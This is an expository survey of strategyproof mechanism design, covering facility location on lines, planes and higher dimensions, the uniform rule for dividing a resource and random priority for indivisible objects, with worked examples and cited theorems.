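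An impossibility theorem with three axioms is minimal only if no two of them conflict. For facilities of sizes two and four, anonymity and efficiency already conflict, so also assuming strategyproofness would only weaken the theorem.

For facilities in the plane with capacity limits, Walsh proved that no mechanism satisfies all three axioms when the facilities take three or more agents. Walsh left open the case of four agents and two facilities that take two agents each. The published definition of anonymity settles both cases.

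Anonymity and Pareto efficiency conflict even without strategyproofness when two facilities take three agents each. Suppose two agents are at each corner of a triangle. One pair must be split between the facilities, and anonymity requires both its members to get the same location, so the facilities are in the same place and all six agents go there. At least one side of the triangle doesn't contain that place. Moving one facility to the nearest point on that side helps three of the four agents at its ends and hurts nobody. The same argument works for a larger capacity k, with groups of k − 1, k − 1 and 2 at the corners.

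When there are two facilities and each can serve only two agents, a mechanism can satisfy any two of the axioms but not all three. A serial dictatorship is efficient and strategyproof. Building both facilities at the coordinate-wise minimum is anonymous and strategyproof. Minimising the total distance, while assigning agents who share a location to the same facility, is anonymous and efficient.

To see that the three axioms conflict, put two of the four agents at a point q. Anonymity and efficiency then require a facility at q for those two, and the other two agents share a facility on the segment between them. The rule that places this shared facility would be a single-facility mechanism for two agents that satisfies all three axioms, which the theorem for the plane rules out.

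### Facilities that nobody wants nearby

For a waste site or a prison, each agent has a worst point, called its *dip*, and prefers sites further away from it. The region must be bounded, or there would always be a better site further out.

On a street, each agent's favourite site is the end further from its dip. A majority vote between the two ends is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof. The same vote was inefficient for a bus stop, but here every voter on the winning side gets its favourite site. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024) cites proofs that every strategyproof mechanism on a line has at most two possible outcomes when all agents have single-dipped preferences.

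In *On the location of public bads*, Öztürk, Peters and Storcken (2012) studied polygons in the plane, with agents who care only about being far from the bad. They call a corner *single-best* if it is the unique furthest point from some place in the polygon. They proved that every efficient and strategyproof mechanism is a dictatorship unless the polygon has exactly two single-best corners, or exactly four that form a rectangle.

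Triangles illustrate the reason. In a triangle with three acute angles, each corner is the unique best location for some agent, and agents can rank the corners in all six possible orders, depending on where they are. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then leaves only dictatorships. If one angle is 90 degrees or more, no agent has that corner as their unique furthest point, and a majority vote between the other two corners works.

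Öztürk and colleagues show that, for polygons with two single-best corners and under mild assumptions about ties, the efficient and strategyproof mechanisms are exactly the committee votes between those corners. A committee vote specifies which groups can impose a corner, and a group that can impose a corner can still do so when it gains supporters.

In a rectangle, their example takes one majority vote between left and right and another between top and bottom. This is strategyproof because squared distance is a sum over the two axes. It can be inefficient when the number of agents is even, although they say it is efficient. On a square with corners at 0 and 1, let the agents be at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.1). Both votes are tied, and their tie-breaking rule selects (1, 0), which is about 0.61 from each agent. The opposite corner, (0, 1), is about 0.98 from each, so both prefer it. When the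 number of agents is odd and nobody's dip is on a midline, some agent is on the winning side of both votes and gets its best site, so the outcome is efficient.

*Strategy-proof location of a public bad on a disc* (2013) proves that every efficient and strategyproof mechanism in this setting is a dictatorship, so none is anonymous.

*Strategy-proof location of public bads in an interval* (Lahiri and Storcken, 2019) studies several unwanted facilities on a line. The efficient and strategyproof mechanisms put all the facilities at the ends, again by votes in which gaining support never makes an option lose.

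Some people want a facility such as a dog park nearby, and others want it far away. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that if the planner knows who is in which group, every strategyproof mechanism on a line works in two steps. First, those who want it nearby report their peaks, which narrows the choice to one site or to two sites with no other possible outcome between them. If there are two, the others then report their dips, and the mechanism uses all the reports to choose between the two sites. If the planner doesn't know who is in which group, and agents may have any single-peaked or single-dipped preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility applies again.

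## Choosing among the mechanisms that remain

A designer who accepts anonymity, Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness still has to place n − 1 phantoms on a line, or choose the direction of the axes in the plane. They can narrow the choice with a further axiom, or compare how far the agents travel under each mechanism.

### Proportional outcomes

Suppose three people split a budget between two projects, and each reports the share, a point in [0, 1], that they want the second project to get. Two report 0 and the third reports 1. The ordinary median gives the second project nothing, although a third of the group wants to spend everything on it.

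A mechanism is *proportional* if, whenever every agent reports 0 or 1, the outcome is the fraction of agents who report 1. In the proof of Moulin's theorem, pₖ was the outcome when k agents report 1 and the others report 0, so a proportional mechanism has pₖ = k/n. The phantoms at 0 and 1 cancel out, and the remaining phantoms are evenly spaced at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. This mechanism is called the *uniform median*. With three agents, its phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3.

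| Mechanism | Reports 0, 0, 1 | Reports 0, 0, 0.3 | Reports 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary median | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uniform median | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both phantoms at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average (not strategyproof) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

The uniform median equals the average when every report is at an endpoint, but not always otherwise. When two of three agents report 0, the third can get any point from 0 to 1/3 by reporting it, so an agent at 0.3 gets its favourite point, whereas the average would be 0.1.

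Jennings and colleagues credit Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan with the first characterisation. Among anonymous and continuous mechanisms for a budget problem of this kind, only the uniform median is proportional and strategyproof. Jennings and colleagues show that this result holds without assuming anonymity or continuity. Proportionality fixes all 2ⁿ numbers in Moulin's min-max form, and each depends only on the size of its group, so the mechanism is anonymous. It is also efficient, because p₀ = 0 and pₙ = 1.

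Proportionality therefore makes two of the original axioms, anonymity and Pareto efficiency, redundant. For peak-only mechanisms on [0, 1], neither proportionality nor strategyproofness can be dropped, because the average violates only strategyproofness and the ordinary median violates only proportionality.

Jennings and colleagues also give a statistical argument for even spacing. If the agents' favourites are independent and uniformly distributed on [0, 1], the uniform median has the lowest expected sum of squared distances of all strategyproof mechanisms. For any given reports, the average minimises the sum of squares. Suppose the outcome is a phantom at a, with k reports above it. On average, the reports above a are at (1 + a)/2 and those below are at a/2, so the expected average of all n reports is a/2 + k/(2n). This equals a exactly when a = k/n.

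A designer who expects the number of agents to change may want a condition that links the phantoms for different group sizes. *Consistency* requires that if two separate groups would each get the outcome a, the combined group also gets a. Using the median for three voters and the minimum for six violates this, because two groups that each report 0, 1 and 1 would both get 1, but together they would get 0. Jennings and colleagues prove that the consistent, anonymous and strategyproof mechanisms are those that place the phantoms for n agents at g(k/n), with the same curve g for every n. The uniform median has g(x) = x.

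### Outcomes that move with the reports

Translation equivariance, the condition from Jia's structural theorem, requires that if every report shifts by the same amount, the outcome shifts by that amount too. The uniform median violates it. Reports of 0, 0 and 0.3 give an outcome of 0.3, but raising every report by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of the required 0.8.

On a line, this condition rules out finite phantoms, because moving the reports past a phantom would change the rank of the chosen report. This leaves n mechanisms, which choose the lowest report, the second-lowest and so on. In more dimensions, Jia's theorem also leaves only fixed ranks, if no single agent can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

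Proportionality and translation equivariance are therefore incompatible for two or more agents. Which one is appropriate depends on whether the ends of the interval have a special meaning. A budget share of 0 does, because the project then gets nothing. The end of a long street usually does not, so having a third of the residents at the far end is no reason to put a bus stop a third of the way along.

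A symmetry condition requires that reversing the direction of the street reverse the outcome. Rank k meets this condition only if k = n + 1 − k, which leaves only the ordinary median when n is odd and no rank when n is even.

### A lottery over ranks

In *Random Rank*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022) strengthen proportionality to an axiom they call Strong Proportionality. It applies whenever the agents are at two locations, not only at 0 and 1, and requires the group at each location to travel the same total distance. For reports of 0, 0 and 0.3 on [0, 1], the facility must go to 0.1, so that each group travels 0.2 in total.

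No deterministic strategyproof mechanism satisfies this axiom. In the example, the agent at 0.3 can report 0.9, and the axiom then requires the facility to be at 0.3, where that agent lives.

Aziz and colleagues' solution is a lottery called Random Rank. It draws k uniformly from 1 to n and puts the facility at the k-th highest report. For reports of 0, 0 and 0.3, the facility goes to 0 with probability 2/3 and to 0.3 with probability 1/3. The two agents at 0 each travel 0.1 on average and the third travels 0.2, so each group's expected total distance is 0.2. They prove that Random Rank is the only randomised mechanism that satisfies Strong Proportionality in expectation and is anonymous and strategyproof whatever the draw.

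The theorem requires anonymity after any random draw as well as before it. If a mechanism draws an agent's name at random and builds at that agent's home, every report has the same 1/n chance of being chosen. But the agent drawn is then a dictator, whereas building at the report of a given rank is an anonymous rule.

Aziz and colleagues also show that a designer can get stronger fairness guarantees after the draw if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. Their mechanism, AverageOrRandomRank, combines Random Rank with the average.

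### Total distance on a line

The other approach is to compare the distances agents travel. A mechanism's *approximation ratio* is the largest factor by which its total distance can exceed the smallest possible total for the same agents.

On a line, the ordinary median minimises the total distance, so its ratio is 1. If the facility moves away from the median, at least half of the agents travel further by the full length of the move, and the others save at most that length. For an even number of agents, any point between the two middle reports minimises the total, so the designer can place equal numbers of phantoms at the two ends and put the last one anywhere.

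On a line, the total distance under an efficient mechanism is at most n − 1 times the minimum. If the agents are spread over a stretch of length D, the minimum total is at least D. An efficient mechanism places the facility within this stretch, where the total is at most the larger of the totals at the two ends. At either end, one agent travels nothing and the others travel at most D each, so the total is at most (n − 1)D. Choosing the lowest report reaches a ratio of n − 1 when one agent is at 0 and the others are at 1.

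The uniform median also reaches this ratio. Suppose 100 agents are at 0 and one is at 1/101. The lowest phantom is also at 1/101, so the facility goes there. The total distance is 100/101, while building at 0 would give 1/101. The ratio is 100, yet nobody travels more than 1% of the interval. The approximation ratio measures relative losses, so it can be very high even when the agents live close together and travel only a short way. A designer on a bounded interval should also look at the absolute distances before rejecting a mechanism because of its ratio.

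Random Rank does better on this measure. Its expected total distance is the average of the totals from placing the facility at each agent's home, and two agents are never further apart than the sum of their distances to the best site. The expected total is therefore at most 2 − 2/n times the minimum.

### Total distance in the plane

In the plane, the geometric median minimises the total distance, but agents can manipulate it. Any strategyproof mechanism must therefore sometimes travel further than necessary in total. Goel and Hann-Caruthers calculated the approximation ratio of the coordinate-wise median for an odd number of agents n:

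√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

For three agents this is √5/2, or about 1.118. It rises to about 1.202 for five agents and 1.400 for 101, and approaches √2, or about 1.414, as n grows. For an even number of agents it is exactly √2.

In the worst case for three agents, one is at (−2, 0), another at (2, 0) and the third at (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5. Building at (0, 1) would reduce this to 2√5, or about 4.47. In the worst case for five agents, two are at (3, 0), one at (−3, 0) and two at (0, 2). The median is again (0, 0), because the middle value of each coordinate is 0. The total distance is 13, compared with 3√13, or about 10.82, at (0, 2).

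Goel and Hann-Caruthers also proved that no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof mechanism has a lower ratio. Without a characterisation, it would be difficult to prove a statement about every such mechanism, including those that nobody has thought of. With one, the proof is a comparison within a known family:

1. If all agents are at the same place, the smallest possible total is 0. A mechanism with a finite ratio must then build there, so it is unanimous.
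2. By the theorem of Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, a unanimous, anonymous and strategyproof mechanism takes the median with n − 1 phantoms on each axis.
3. If all the reports are far enough from the finite phantoms, the mechanism chooses a fixed rank on each axis. Shifting all the agents together doesn't change the distances between them, so the worst case for these ranks can occur there. The mechanism's ratio is therefore at least as high as that of the fixed-rank rule.
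4. Reversing an axis changes rank k to rank n + 1 − k and leaves the ratio the same. For any reports, the original rule and its reversed versions choose the corners of a rectangle that contains the ordinary median. The total distance is a convex function of the site, so it is at least as large at one of these corners as at the median. The fixed-rank rule's ratio is therefore at least the median's.

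This argument doesn't assume Pareto efficiency. For an odd number of agents in the plane, comparing total distances gives the coordinate-wise median, which is also the result of requiring efficiency.

The worst-case comparison does not help a designer choose the direction of the axes, because rotating the worst case along with the axes gives the same ratio. In the three-agent example, axes turned by 45 degrees put the facility at the best site, (0, 1), but those axes have their own worst case. A designer who knows how the agents' favourites are distributed can use that information to choose the axes. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, cited by Goel and Hann-Caruthers, found that a well-chosen rotation lowers the expected squared distances for some natural distributions.

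### More than two dimensions

Until recently, the best known bound on the ratio in d dimensions was √d, which is 10 in 100 dimensions. It holds because the coordinate-wise median minimises total Manhattan distance, which for any location is at least the total straight-line distance and at most √d times as large.

Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, proved that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547, in any number of dimensions. They fixed the median and the best site and searched for the worst positions of the agents. The only constraint on these positions is that, on each axis, as many agents lie above the median as below it, which let them study each agent's cost separately. They also constructed examples whose ratios approach 1.547 as the number of dimensions grows, so the bound cannot be lowered for this mechanism.

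Jia then proved that for three or more agents in any number of dimensions, no anonymous, deterministic and strategyproof mechanism has a lower ratio than the coordinate-wise median. The second step of the proof for the plane cannot be used in higher dimensions, because no theorem lists all the unanimous mechanisms there. Jia instead shifts all the reports further and further in one direction, shifts the outcomes back, and shows that the results approach the outcomes of a translation-equivariant mechanism whose ratio is no higher than the original's. If that ratio is below n − 1, no single agent can move the outcome arbitrarily far, because the ratio would approach n − 1 if the facility followed one agent far from the others. The structural theorem then leaves only mechanisms with fixed ranks, and the reversal argument completes the proof.

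Since no mechanism satisfies all three axioms in three or more dimensions, this result is a good reason to give up efficiency there and keep the median.

### What anonymity costs

Jia also found a case in which treating agents unequally shortens the worst-case total distance. Suppose four agents in three dimensions are at (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). On each axis the reports are 0, 0, 1 and 2. If the mechanism takes the lower of the two middle reports, the facility goes to (0, 0, 0), with a total distance of 6 + √3, or about 7.73. Building at (1, 1, 1) would give a total of 3√3, or about 5.20. The ratio is (1 + 2√3)/3, or about 1.488. Any other way of choosing between the middle reports has a similar worst case.

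The median that counts one particular agent twice has no tie to break. Jia proved that its ratio is exactly √2 in two or more dimensions. In the example, if the agent at (1, 1, 1) is counted twice, the facility goes to (1, 1, 1), the best site. If the agent at (2, 0, 0) is counted twice, the facility goes to (1, 0, 0), with a total of about 6.89 and a ratio of 1.33.

For four agents in three or more dimensions, anonymity therefore raises the best achievable ratio by at least 5%, from at most 1.414 to at least 1.488. A committee that cares about equal votes would probably accept that increase. In the plane, this mechanism is no better for four agents than the coordinate-wise median, which already achieves √2.

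The advantage of treating agents unequally disappears as their number grows. For any fixed number of dimensions, Jia proved that the best ratio of any deterministic strategyproof mechanism, anonymous or not, approaches the median's worst ratio over all group sizes. The proof turns a mechanism for a very large group into an anonymous one for a small group. Each position in the large group copies a randomly chosen member of the small group, except for a limited number of unusually influential positions, which always report a fixed point. With enough positions, the result hardly depends on the random assignment, so in the limit the mechanism is deterministic and treats the small group's members alike. A better ratio for large groups would therefore contradict the theorem on anonymous mechanisms. So 1.547 is the best ratio that any deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee across all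 group sizes and numbers of dimensions.

### Randomly turned axes

Since every direction of the axes gives the same worst-case ratio, the designer can draw the direction at random before seeing the reports. Barak (2026) showed in *Facility Location Mechanism Design* that this lowers the ratio in the plane from √2 to 4/π (about 1.273) for expected total distance.

The upper bound has a short proof. For any fixed axes, the straight-line total at the median is at most its Manhattan total, which is at most the Manhattan total at the best site. If an agent's direction from the best site makes an angle θ with the first axis, its Manhattan distance from that site is its straight-line distance multiplied by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This factor can be as large as √2, but it averages 4/π over all directions. Averaged over the random axes, the straight-line total at the median is therefore at most 4/π times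 the minimum.

Like Random Rank, this mechanism is a lottery over rules that a characterisation lists. For an odd number of agents, every rule it can draw is anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient. An agent who learns the direction of the axes before reporting still has no reason to lie.

The gain from random axes depends on how the designer adds up the distances. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* covers costs calculated by raising each distance to a power p between 1 and 2, adding the results and taking the p-th root. A higher p gives long journeys more weight. The ratio rises from 4/π at p = 1 to about 1.353 at p = 1.5, and approaches √2, the ratio for fixed axes, as p approaches 2. It is not yet known whether a different randomised mechanism could do better than random axes.

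### The longest journey

A designer may care more about the agent who has to travel furthest. On a line, the maximum distance is smallest when the facility is halfway between the two outermost agents, but no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee less than twice that distance. Suppose two agents are at 0 and 1, so the smallest possible maximum is 0.5. If the facility is at 0 or 1, or outside the interval, the ratio is at least 2. Otherwise it is at some point y between them. Now suppose the second agent lives at y. The facility must still be at y, because otherwise that agent could get it there by reporting 1. The first agent then travels y, which is twice the smallest possible maximum of y/2.

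Every efficient mechanism on a line achieves this ratio of 2, because its outcome lies between the outermost agents. The designer therefore cannot use the maximum distance to decide where to place the phantoms.

*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) uses a measure that does distinguish between them, which is 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' utilities. An agent's utility on [0, 1] is 1 minus its distance from the facility. The Gini index is 0 when all utilities are equal and rises with inequality, so higher values of Walsh's measure are better. Choosing the lowest report can fall short of the best value by a factor of n, and choosing the ordinary median by a factor of 2. Placing all the phantoms at 0.5 does much better.

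With two agents, Moulin's theorem reduces the search for the best mechanism to choosing the position a of one phantom. Suppose a is at most 0.5. If the agents are at a and 1, the facility goes to a, and the ratio is (2 + 2a)/(1 + 3a). This is at least 6/5, with equality only at a = 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds for phantoms above 0.5. The uniform median also has its phantom at 0.5, so proportionality and this measure of equality lead to the same mechanism. With three agents they lead to different mechanisms, since proportionality puts the phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 and the equality measure puts both at 0.5.

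Walsh claims that phantoms at 0.5 guarantee a factor of 6/5 for any number of agents, but this is slightly too low. With three agents at 0 and two at 0.5, the facility goes to 0.5, which gives three agents a utility of 0.5 and two a utility of 1, for a Gini index of 6/35. A facility at 0.25 would make all five equally well off, so the ratio is 1/(1 − 6/35) = 35/29, or about 1.207. Walsh's proof assumes that the most unequal case has only one agent at the facility. The error is small because no agent's utility falls below 0.5, so the ratio never exceeds (1 + √2)/2, which is also about 1.207.

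Lotteries can shorten the longest journey on a line. A mechanism by Procaccia and Tennenholtz chooses the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the point halfway between them with probability 1/2. Its expected maximum distance is at most 1.5 times the minimum, which is the best possible. However, it is strategyproof only in expectation. If an agent exaggerates and moves one end of the range outwards by 4 metres, the midpoint moves by 2 metres. The chosen point is then at most 2 metres closer to the agent with probability 1/2 and 4 metres farther away with probability 1/4, so on average the agent gains nothing. An agent who knew that the draw would select the midpoint would have a reason to lie.

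Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* that the result depends on whether we take the maximum before or after the random draw. If a fair coin decides between the leftmost and the rightmost report, every agent's expected distance is half the length of the range, and no mechanism can make the largest expected distance smaller. But one of the two outermost agents always travels the full length, so the expected maximum distance is twice the smallest possible.

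In the plane, choosing a random corner of a randomly rotated box around the reports keeps the largest expected distance within 1.598 times the minimum. For the expected maximum distance, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below about 1.605, and none is known to guarantee a constant better than 2, which a dictatorship achieves. As the number of dimensions grows, the best possible ratio approaches 2 on both measures, so lotteries lose their advantage over a dictatorship.

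The coordinate-wise median has a ratio of 2 for the maximum distance in one and two dimensions, but its ratio approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.41, as the number of dimensions grows, which is worse than a dictatorship. This happens because the median can lie outside the smallest ball that contains all the agents. If the ball has radius r, the median can be almost √2 · r from its centre, and an agent on the opposite side then travels that distance plus r. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that randomly rotating the axes brings the ratio back to 2 in any number of dimensions. Drawing the axes at random therefore improves the guarantee on total distance in the plane without giving the worst-off agent a weaker guarantee than a dictatorship would.

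## Dividing a resource under the same three axioms

When a group divides a fixed total, each agent gets its own share and cares only about that share, whereas a bus stop is in the same place for everyone. Anonymity, Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness also apply to division, and exactly one mechanism satisfies all three, whatever the number of agents.

Suppose three colleagues must divide 100 hours of paid work. Each has single-peaked preferences over their own share, and their ideal shares are 20, 50 and 70 hours. These add up to 140, so at least one of them must get less than they want. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, motivates the problem with a similar example of partners who share the work of a business.

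Two of the axioms need restating:

- Anonymity requires that agents who swap reports also swap shares.
- Efficiency becomes a simple test. If the ideals add up to more than the total, nobody may get more than their ideal. If they add up to less, nobody may get less. Otherwise one agent would have too much and another too little, and both would gain if the first gave the second a few hours.

### The uniform rule

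The *uniform rule* gives everyone their ideal, subject to a common limit. For a total T and ideals p₁, …, pₙ, agent i's share is

- min{pᵢ, λ} if the ideals add up to at least T, and
- max{pᵢ, μ} if they add up to less.

The cap λ or the floor μ is the number that makes the shares add up to T. In the example, the cap is 40 and the shares are 20, 40 and 40. If the ideals were 10, 20 and 40, the floor would be 30 and the shares 30, 30 and 40.

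Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only efficient, anonymous and strategyproof mechanism when agents report their complete preferences, which can be any continuous single-peaked ones. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) extends the theorem to any larger class of single-peaked preferences.

The uniform rule is strategyproof. For example, the agent who wants 50 hours and gets 40 cannot do better by lying. If it reports 40 or more, the cap stays at 40. If it reports slightly less than 40, it gets only what it reports. If it reports so little that the ideals add up to less than 100, every other agent gets at least its ideal. None of them got more than its ideal before the lie, so together they now get at least as much as before, leaving at most 40 hours for the agent who lied. The same argument, with the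 inequalities reversed, applies to a floor.

### Why no other mechanism works

The proof that only the uniform rule satisfies the three axioms starts like the proof for the line. Suppose that, with the other agents' reports fixed, two preferences with the same ideal give an agent different shares. By efficiency, both shares are on the same side of the ideal, so an agent who gets the share further from it would gain by reporting the other preference. An agent's share therefore depends only on its ideal, and Step 1 of the proof for the line shows that the mechanism clamps this ideal to an interval. Under the uniform rule, for example, when the others report 20 and 70, the second agent can get anything from 10 to 40 hours.

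Now suppose an agent that reports 100 gets b hours, which is the upper end of its interval. If it lowers its report to p and the reports still add up to at least 100, efficiency rules out a share above p. The agent therefore gets the smaller of p and b. This fact and anonymity determine every share in the example:

| Reports | Shares | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 33.3 each | Anonymity |
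| 100, 50, 100 | 33.3 each | The second agent gets the smaller of 50 and 33.3, and the other two split the rest equally |
| 100, 50, 70 | 33.3 each | The second and third agents each get 33.3 in the same way |
| 20, 100, 100 | 20, 40, 40 | The first agent gets the smaller of 20 and 33.3, and the other two split the rest equally |
| 20, 50, 100 | 20, 40, 40 | The first agent gets 20 as before, and the second gets the smaller of 50 and 40 |
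| 20, 50, 70 | 20, 40, 40 | The first agent gets 20 as before, and the third gets the smaller of 70 and 40 |

The same steps work for any number of agents. If the ideals add up to less than the total, the argument starts with everyone reporting 0. Sprumont's proof first shows that the mechanism is continuous, then uses a similar recursion.

The argument uses anonymity only to give equal shares to agents with identical preferences. That weaker requirement, *equal treatment of equals*, can therefore replace anonymity, a result that *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) credits to Ching (1994). Sprumont showed that *envy-freeness*, under which no agent prefers another's share to its own, can also replace anonymity.

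Strategyproofness can also be weakened if other conditions are added. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) rules out only obvious lies, roughly those whose best or worst possible result is better than the corresponding result of honesty. Besides this and efficiency, it requires that an agent whose ideal is an equal share gets it, and that if some agents leave with their shares, dividing the remainder again does not change the others' shares. The uniform rule is again the only rule that meets all these conditions.

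### Three mechanisms that each fail one axiom

Sprumont shows that each axiom is independent of the other two with one mechanism per axiom, and the colleagues' numbers illustrate all three:

| Mechanism | Shares for ideals of 20, 50 and 70 | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the agents in a fixed order | 20, 50, 30 | Anonymity |
| Divide equally | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | Pareto efficiency |
| Divide in proportion to the ideals | 14.3, 35.7, 50 | Strategyproofness |

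Under the fixed order, each agent takes its ideal share or whatever is left, whichever is smaller, and the last agent also takes any surplus. Nobody can gain by lying, and the shares are always efficient. But if the second and third agents swap reports, the shares change from 20, 50 and 30 to 20, 70 and 10, whereas anonymity requires 20, 30 and 50.

Like the constant mechanisms on a line, equal division is anonymous and strategyproof but inefficient. The first agent has more hours than it wants, while the others have fewer than they want. If the first agent gave the second 10 hours, both would be better off.

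Proportional division is anonymous and efficient but not strategyproof. The second agent wants 50 hours and gets 35.7 if it reports that truthfully, 47.1 if it reports 80, and exactly 50 if it reports 90.

### Why one mechanism remains here and a family on the line

On the line, the outcome is the median of the reports and the phantoms. In a division problem, each agent's share is the median of its ideal share and the two ends of an interval determined by the other agents' reports.

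The theorems differ because of the extreme reports. When some agents report one end of the line and the rest report the other, any point in between is efficient and anonymity doesn't rule any of them out, so the designer is free to choose the phantoms. In a division problem where k agents want everything and the others want nothing, efficiency requires that the others get nothing, and anonymity requires that each of the k agents gets 1/k of the total. If nobody wants anything, each agent gets an equal share. The axioms fix the shares in both cases, so the designer has no parameters to choose.

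With two agents, we can compare the theorems directly, because agent 1's share also determines agent 2's. If agent 1 wants 70 of 100 hours and agent 2 wants 60, their favourite values for agent 1's share are 70 and 40. The division problem is therefore a location problem on a line from 0 to 100, and an efficient median has one phantom. Anonymity in the location problem allows the phantom to be at 80, because a median counts every vote equally. If both agents wanted all 100 hours, agent 1 would then get 80 and agent 2 would get 20. Anonymity in the division problem rules this out and requires the phantom to be at 50. With ideals of 70 and 60, each agent gets 50 hours. With ideals of 30 and 90, the median of 30, 10 and 50 is 30, so agent 1 gets 30 hours and agent 2 gets 70, as under the uniform rule.

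### Joint constraints on the shares

Sometimes constraints rule out some divisions of the total. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, discusses an example from Moulin in which four partners divide 100 shares in a company, and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. Their ideals are 10, 15, 35 and 40, which add up to 100, but the last two partners would together hold 75, which is above the limit.

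The *uniform-gains* rule, which Moulin introduced in 2017, starts from equal division and moves each agent towards its ideal. It makes the smallest move as large as the constraints allow, then the next smallest, and so on. Here the last two partners can together gain at most 16 shares, so each partner moves by 8 and the result is 17, 17, 33 and 33. Without joint constraints, the rule matches the uniform rule.

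This example also shows why Sprumont's proof does not carry over. The first two partners get more than their ideals and the last two get less, yet the division is efficient because the limit of 66 prevents any improvement. Sprumont's proof relies on efficiency putting every agent on the same side of its ideal to show that an agent's share depends only on its ideal.

Chen proves that uniform gains is still the only rule satisfying efficiency, anonymity and strategyproofness for two to six agents, provided the set of allowed divisions is bounded, closed, convex and symmetric across agents. Whether this holds for seven or more agents is an open question. It does hold for any number of agents under a fourth condition, that an agent's share depends only on its own ideal when the others' reports are fixed. Moulin's earlier characterisation assumed continuity and ruled out manipulation by groups,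 and Moulin had asked whether ruling out manipulation by individuals would be enough. Chen shows that it is for two to six agents, even without continuity.

### Several goods at once

With more than one good, the uniform rule can be applied to each good separately. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that this is strategyproof but not efficient. Suppose two agents each want 80 of the 100 units of bread and 80 of the 100 units of wine. The rule gives each agent 50 units of each good. If one cares mainly about bread and the other mainly about wine, both would gain from a trade.

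These trades disappear if every agent values a unit of each good equally, up to its ideal amount. Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fractional Assignment with $\ell_1$ Preferences*. There are as many goods as agents, and one unit of each good. Each agent receives fractions of the goods that add up to one, and wants to minimise the sum of absolute differences from its ideal mixture.

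Suppose three people share a laboratory, a gym and a study room, each of which one person can use at a time. The first wants to spend the whole day in the laboratory. The other two want half a day there and half a day in the gym. Kawase and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which divide the day as follows:

| | First person: laboratory, gym, study | Each of the others: laboratory, gym, study |
|---|---|---|
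| Ideal | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Water filling | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| Quadratic programming | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

*Water filling* raises all fractions at the same speed, stopping each at its ideal, until the room is full. If every fraction reaches its ideal first, it then fills the remaining time. When people want more time than the room has, this is the uniform rule's cap. *Quadratic programming* takes the allocations with the smallest total difference from the ideals and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared fractions.

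Both mechanisms are efficient, strategyproof and envy-free, and both are anonymous because neither uses the agents' names. The three axioms therefore do not single out one mechanism, even with envy-freeness added. Of the two, only water filling prevents groups from gaining by lying together. However, quadratic programming can give the worst-off of n agents n/2 times as much of what it wants as water filling does, and it never gives the worst-off agent less than half as much as water filling does.

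### Objects that nobody can split

A deterministic mechanism that gives each agent one whole object, such as a flat or a school place, cannot treat two agents alike if both want the same object most. The standard solution is *random priority*, also known as random serial dictatorship, which puts the agents in a random order and lets each in turn take its favourite remaining object.

Suppose two agents rank three flats in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. Averaged over the six possible picking orders, each of the first two gets A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3. The third gets B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

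With lotteries, the axioms need new definitions. *Ex post* efficiency requires every allocation the lottery can produce to be efficient. Equal treatment gives agents with the same ranking the same chance of getting each object. Strategyproofness means that an agent who reports its true ranking maximises its chance of getting one of its k favourite objects, for every k.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed in 2001 that for three agents and three objects, only random priority's probabilities satisfy all three axioms. Whether this holds for larger numbers long remained an open question. Basteck and Ehlers found other mechanisms that satisfy the axioms for five or more agents and five or more objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) settled the remaining cases in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. With at least two agents and two objects, only random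 priority's probabilities satisfy the axioms if there are at most three agents, or if there are four agents and four objects. In every other case, other mechanisms satisfy them too.

For other sizes, a characterisation needs stronger axioms. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, replace strategyproofness with *obvious strategyproofness*, which requires that whenever an agent has to act, the worst result it can get by being honest is at least as good as the best it can get by lying. Random priority meets this condition if the agents choose in turn, since each takes the best object left. It does not if they submit complete rankings beforehand, because an agent who honestly submits A, B, C may end up with C, while one who submits B, A, C may get B. Honesty is still the best strategy, but this is harder to see. Pycia and Troyan prove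 that random priority is the only mechanism that is Pareto efficient, obviously strategyproof and symmetric, meaning that renaming the agents only renames them in the lottery.

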